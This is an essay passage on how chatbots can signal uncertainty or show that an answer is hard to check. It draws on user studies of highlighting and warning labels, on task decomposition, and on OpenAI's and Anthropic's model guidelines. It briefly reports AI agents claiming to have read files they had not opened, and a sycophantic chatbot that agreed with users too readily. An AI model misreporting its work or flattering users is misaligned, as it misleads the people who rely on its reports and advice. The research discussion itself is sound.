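A confidence signal for a whole answer doesn't show which part is doubtful, so some researchers have tried marking smaller pieces. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 US graduates eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw uncertain words shaded red, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information. Everyone could open the links in the answer or use a Google search panel.

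| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the AI | Final answer right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| For the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| For each step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| For each word | 73.0% | 64.8% |

Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often, and none of the displays made them significantly more accurate. The scored steps made people check less. People who saw them clicked a link on 32% of the questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who were shown no uncertainty.

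Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. But the model produced those scores itself, so people who relied on them were letting the AI check its own work. It is unclear whether this hurt them, because outside checks may not have helped much either. One participant reported verifying carefully by web search and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right.

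Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested three interventions with 400 participants, using law-school logic questions and estimates from pictures. The interventions were a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and answers that implied their conclusion without stating it. According to Blanchard and colleagues, all three reduced overreliance in at least some set-ups, but they generally didn't help people rely on the AI more appropriately. Some participants felt more confident after making bad decisions.

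Highlighting may work better when it shows people where they will need to do something. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which programmers finished faster when the tool highlighted the code they were most likely to have to edit. A programmer knows what to do with the highlighted code, but a patient who sees the word "safe" shaded red doesn't know what to do about it.

### Signals before the user delegates

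All these signals come with the answer, after the user has delegated the task. *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) proposes showing some of the information earlier. The system would use records from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. A program sorts the prompts into 30 types of task. For each type, it calculates how often each model wins and how often the vote is a tie.

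The system would show the user what type of task the request seems to be and let them correct the label. It would then choose the model with the best record on that type of task. If ties are common, it would add safeguards, such as asking a clarifying question, citing sources, setting out a step-by-step plan or having a second model audit the answer. The user would see the reasons for these choices before the work starts.

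Gu found that the task types help to predict which model wins and how difficult a prompt is. Nobody has tested whether the cues help users. The data also have a problem when answers are hard to check, because a win shows only that a voter preferred the answer. If voters can't tell which answer about two medicines is right, they may choose the more polished one, and the system would recommend the model that is best at sounding right. A high rate of ties might be a better clue that an answer is hard to check, since voters may call a tie when they can't tell the answers apart. But they may also call a tie when both answers are excellent.

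### Arguments for and against signalling

Users are poor at guessing which answers need checking. *VizCopilot* (2025), which tested a tool for checking workplace chatbots' answers, found that people checked less when a request felt simple, though it often wasn't. A chatbot could correct this impression by saying how hard each answer is to check.

Telling users that an answer is hard to check could also correct what they learn from experience. On a tax answer, a note saying "you wouldn't usually find out if this were wrong" would remind the user that not having noticed any errors is little evidence that the answers are right.

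I think the best argument for telling users that an answer is hard to check is that this depends less than a confidence signal does on the model's ability to detect its own errors. If a model assigns high confidence to a wrong answer about two medicines, its confidence signal will be misleading. It can still identify that the question is about drug interactions and that most people can't judge the answer by reading it. The note would appear on both right and wrong answers and be accurate in either case.

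People may still ignore a warning that an answer is hard to check. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants rated their trust in paragraphs of advice at 3.94 out of 5 on average, and generally found them credible whichever disclaimer they saw. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that agreed with its users too readily. Among 2,610 people, the two most explicit labels made participants slightly less trusting of the chatbot and slightly less willing to use it again, but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them. Some people also discount warnings as legal cover. One participant in the "I'm not sure" experiment thought the AI hedged "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong".

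These were warnings about the AI, and none gave the reader anything specific to do. A note that describes a ten-minute check might work better, though this is a guess. Such notes would have to be rare, because Tomašev and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people who get too many requests to verify something start approving everything without thinking. They recommend letting routine work through without interruption and demanding attention only when uncertainty or stakes are high, which agrees with the calculation above.

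If warnings are rare, people may take the absence of one as a sign that an answer is safe. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found this with news headlines. In a study of 5,271 people, putting warnings on some false headlines made people believe those headlines a little less, but believe unmarked false headlines more. Readers apparently assumed that somebody had checked the unmarked ones.

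The medical experiment by Kim and colleagues gives a rough idea of whether this happens with chatbots. People who saw no expressions of uncertainty accepted 67.0% of wrong answers. People who saw "It's not clear" on half the answers accepted 67.2% of the wrong answers without the phrase, and in the "I'm not sure" group the figure was 56.4%. So people didn't become more willing to accept unmarked wrong answers, and in one group they seem to have become less willing. However, the experiment lasted only about 20 minutes, and people who have seen a chatbot's warnings for a year may come to depend on them.

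Marking checked answers as well as hard-to-check ones would reduce the risk. Pennycook and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when some true headlines carried a "verified" mark, because readers no longer had to guess what a missing mark meant. A chatbot could say which answers it had compared with a source. It shouldn't call an answer verified just because the user could verify it.

Not knowing the user matters less if the chatbot describes the check and lets them decide whether they can do it. Asked about taking two medicines together, it could say, "Both boxes list their active ingredients. If the same one appears on both, don't take them together without advice." This takes a pharmacist a few seconds to read and teaches a customer how to catch one kind of error. The chatbot should add that different ingredients can also interact, because otherwise passing this check will look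 like proof of safety.

Warnings could also lead people to reject good answers. People who saw "I'm not sure" were less keen to use the AI again than those who saw no uncertainty (2.91 against 3.25 out of 5), though overall the two groups accepted right answers about equally often. With the impersonal wording, people rejected about 17% of right answers that included the phrase and 5% of those that didn't. Someone with a headache who rejects a correct "yes" loses some comfort, but someone who stops taking a prescribed tablet because a chatbot sounded doubtful could be seriously harmed.

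A checkability note, such as "This is probably right, but you couldn't tell if it weren't," might do less of this damage because it makes users doubt their ability to check the answer rather than the answer itself. It isn't known whether people would notice the difference. Researchers could test this by giving one group a confidence note, another a checkability note and a third no note, on right and wrong answers to questions of equal difficulty. They would need to record who checked, how they checked, and what each person finally did.

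### Making the answer checkable instead

A warning leaves all the checking to the user. The chatbot can often help more by making the answer easier to check, for example with the quotations and links discussed earlier. One participant in the *VizCopilot* study didn't trust the tool's summaries and wanted it to point to the exact file that would answer the question. Kim and colleagues found that people rejected more wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, and they suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions.

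Changing an answer's format to make it easier to check has its own risk. *HoT* (2025) had models highlight the facts they used in the question and in the answer. With the highlights, people checked answers faster but were also more likely to believe wrong ones. The highlights show where a fact came from, and a hurried reader may take that as evidence that the reasoning is sound.

The chatbot could also run the check. For a spreadsheet formula, it can add up one month separately and compare the totals, and for a pair of medicines, it can look up their interactions in a reference. Tomašev and colleagues describe four ways to verify delegated work: inspecting the result directly, sending it to a trusted third party, requiring a cryptographic proof, and paying several agents to agree on a verdict. A cryptographic proof can show that a program ran as specified but not that it was the right program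 for the job, and the agents who vote may all make the same mistake.

A chatbot that can run a good check should usually do so instead of telling the user to. But the user then has to trust the chatbot's report of the check, and the AI agents described earlier often reported reading files that they hadn't opened. A useful report would include the source, the date and what the check didn't cover, such as the user's kidney function.

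The third alternative is to split the task. Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", in which nobody delegates a piece of work until there is a precise way to verify the result. If a piece is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the system keeps splitting it until each part fits an available check, such as an automated test. They wrote this mainly for networks of AI agents and haven't tested it on people, but a chatbot could do something similar for one user.

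A layperson can check the two medicines' leaflets for the active ingredients, the class of drug and any warning against that class. The user still needs a pharmacist to say whether a condition they have, or anything else they take, changes the answer, but they now know what to ask.

Splitting a task into pieces and checking each one can improve accuracy considerably if the checks are good. Suppose a task has ten pieces, the AI gets each one right 98% of the time, and errors are independent. The whole task is then right about 82% of the time. If a one-minute check catches 90% of the errors in each piece and the user fixes them, this rises to about 98%. The ten minutes of checking are well worth it for a task that takes a day, but not for one that takes fifteen minutes.

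When a task is split into pieces, every piece can be right and the whole still wrong, as when a contract summary leaves out the cancellation fee. Someone has to check that no piece is missing, which may take as much knowledge as doing the task. Other tasks can hardly be split. A chatbot can separate the salary, the commute and the notice period of a job offer, but whether to accept the offer is still a single question, and nobody can check the answer in advance.

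A note that an answer is hard to check is most useful for the parts that these methods don't cover. After quoting the leaflets and searching the reference, the chatbot could say which part of its answer the user still has to take on trust. That note would be shorter than a general warning and would appear less often.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, say that a model should express uncertainty when doing so would or should influence what the user does, and should be more cautious when a wrong answer could do serious harm. They also rank outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

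Under this ranking, a confident right answer about the medicines is the best result, even if the user can't tell that it is right. The rule for high stakes might still lead the model to add a note, since even a 3% chance of error should influence someone about to take the tablets. But that depends on the model detecting its own uncertainty.

Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should be calibrated, conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. It should also volunteer information that the user would probably want, which could include a way to check the answer. But the constitution also lists needless caveats among the faults of an overcautious assistant.

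The constitution comes closer to checkability when it discusses dependence on AI. It accepts that people sensibly rely on doctors and encyclopedias they can't verify themselves, as long as the source is reliable and they would trust it less if it weren't. A user who never learns which answers were wrong can't adjust their trust in this way. Neither document seems to directly tell a model to say when an answer is hard to check, though doing so would fit the stated aims of both.
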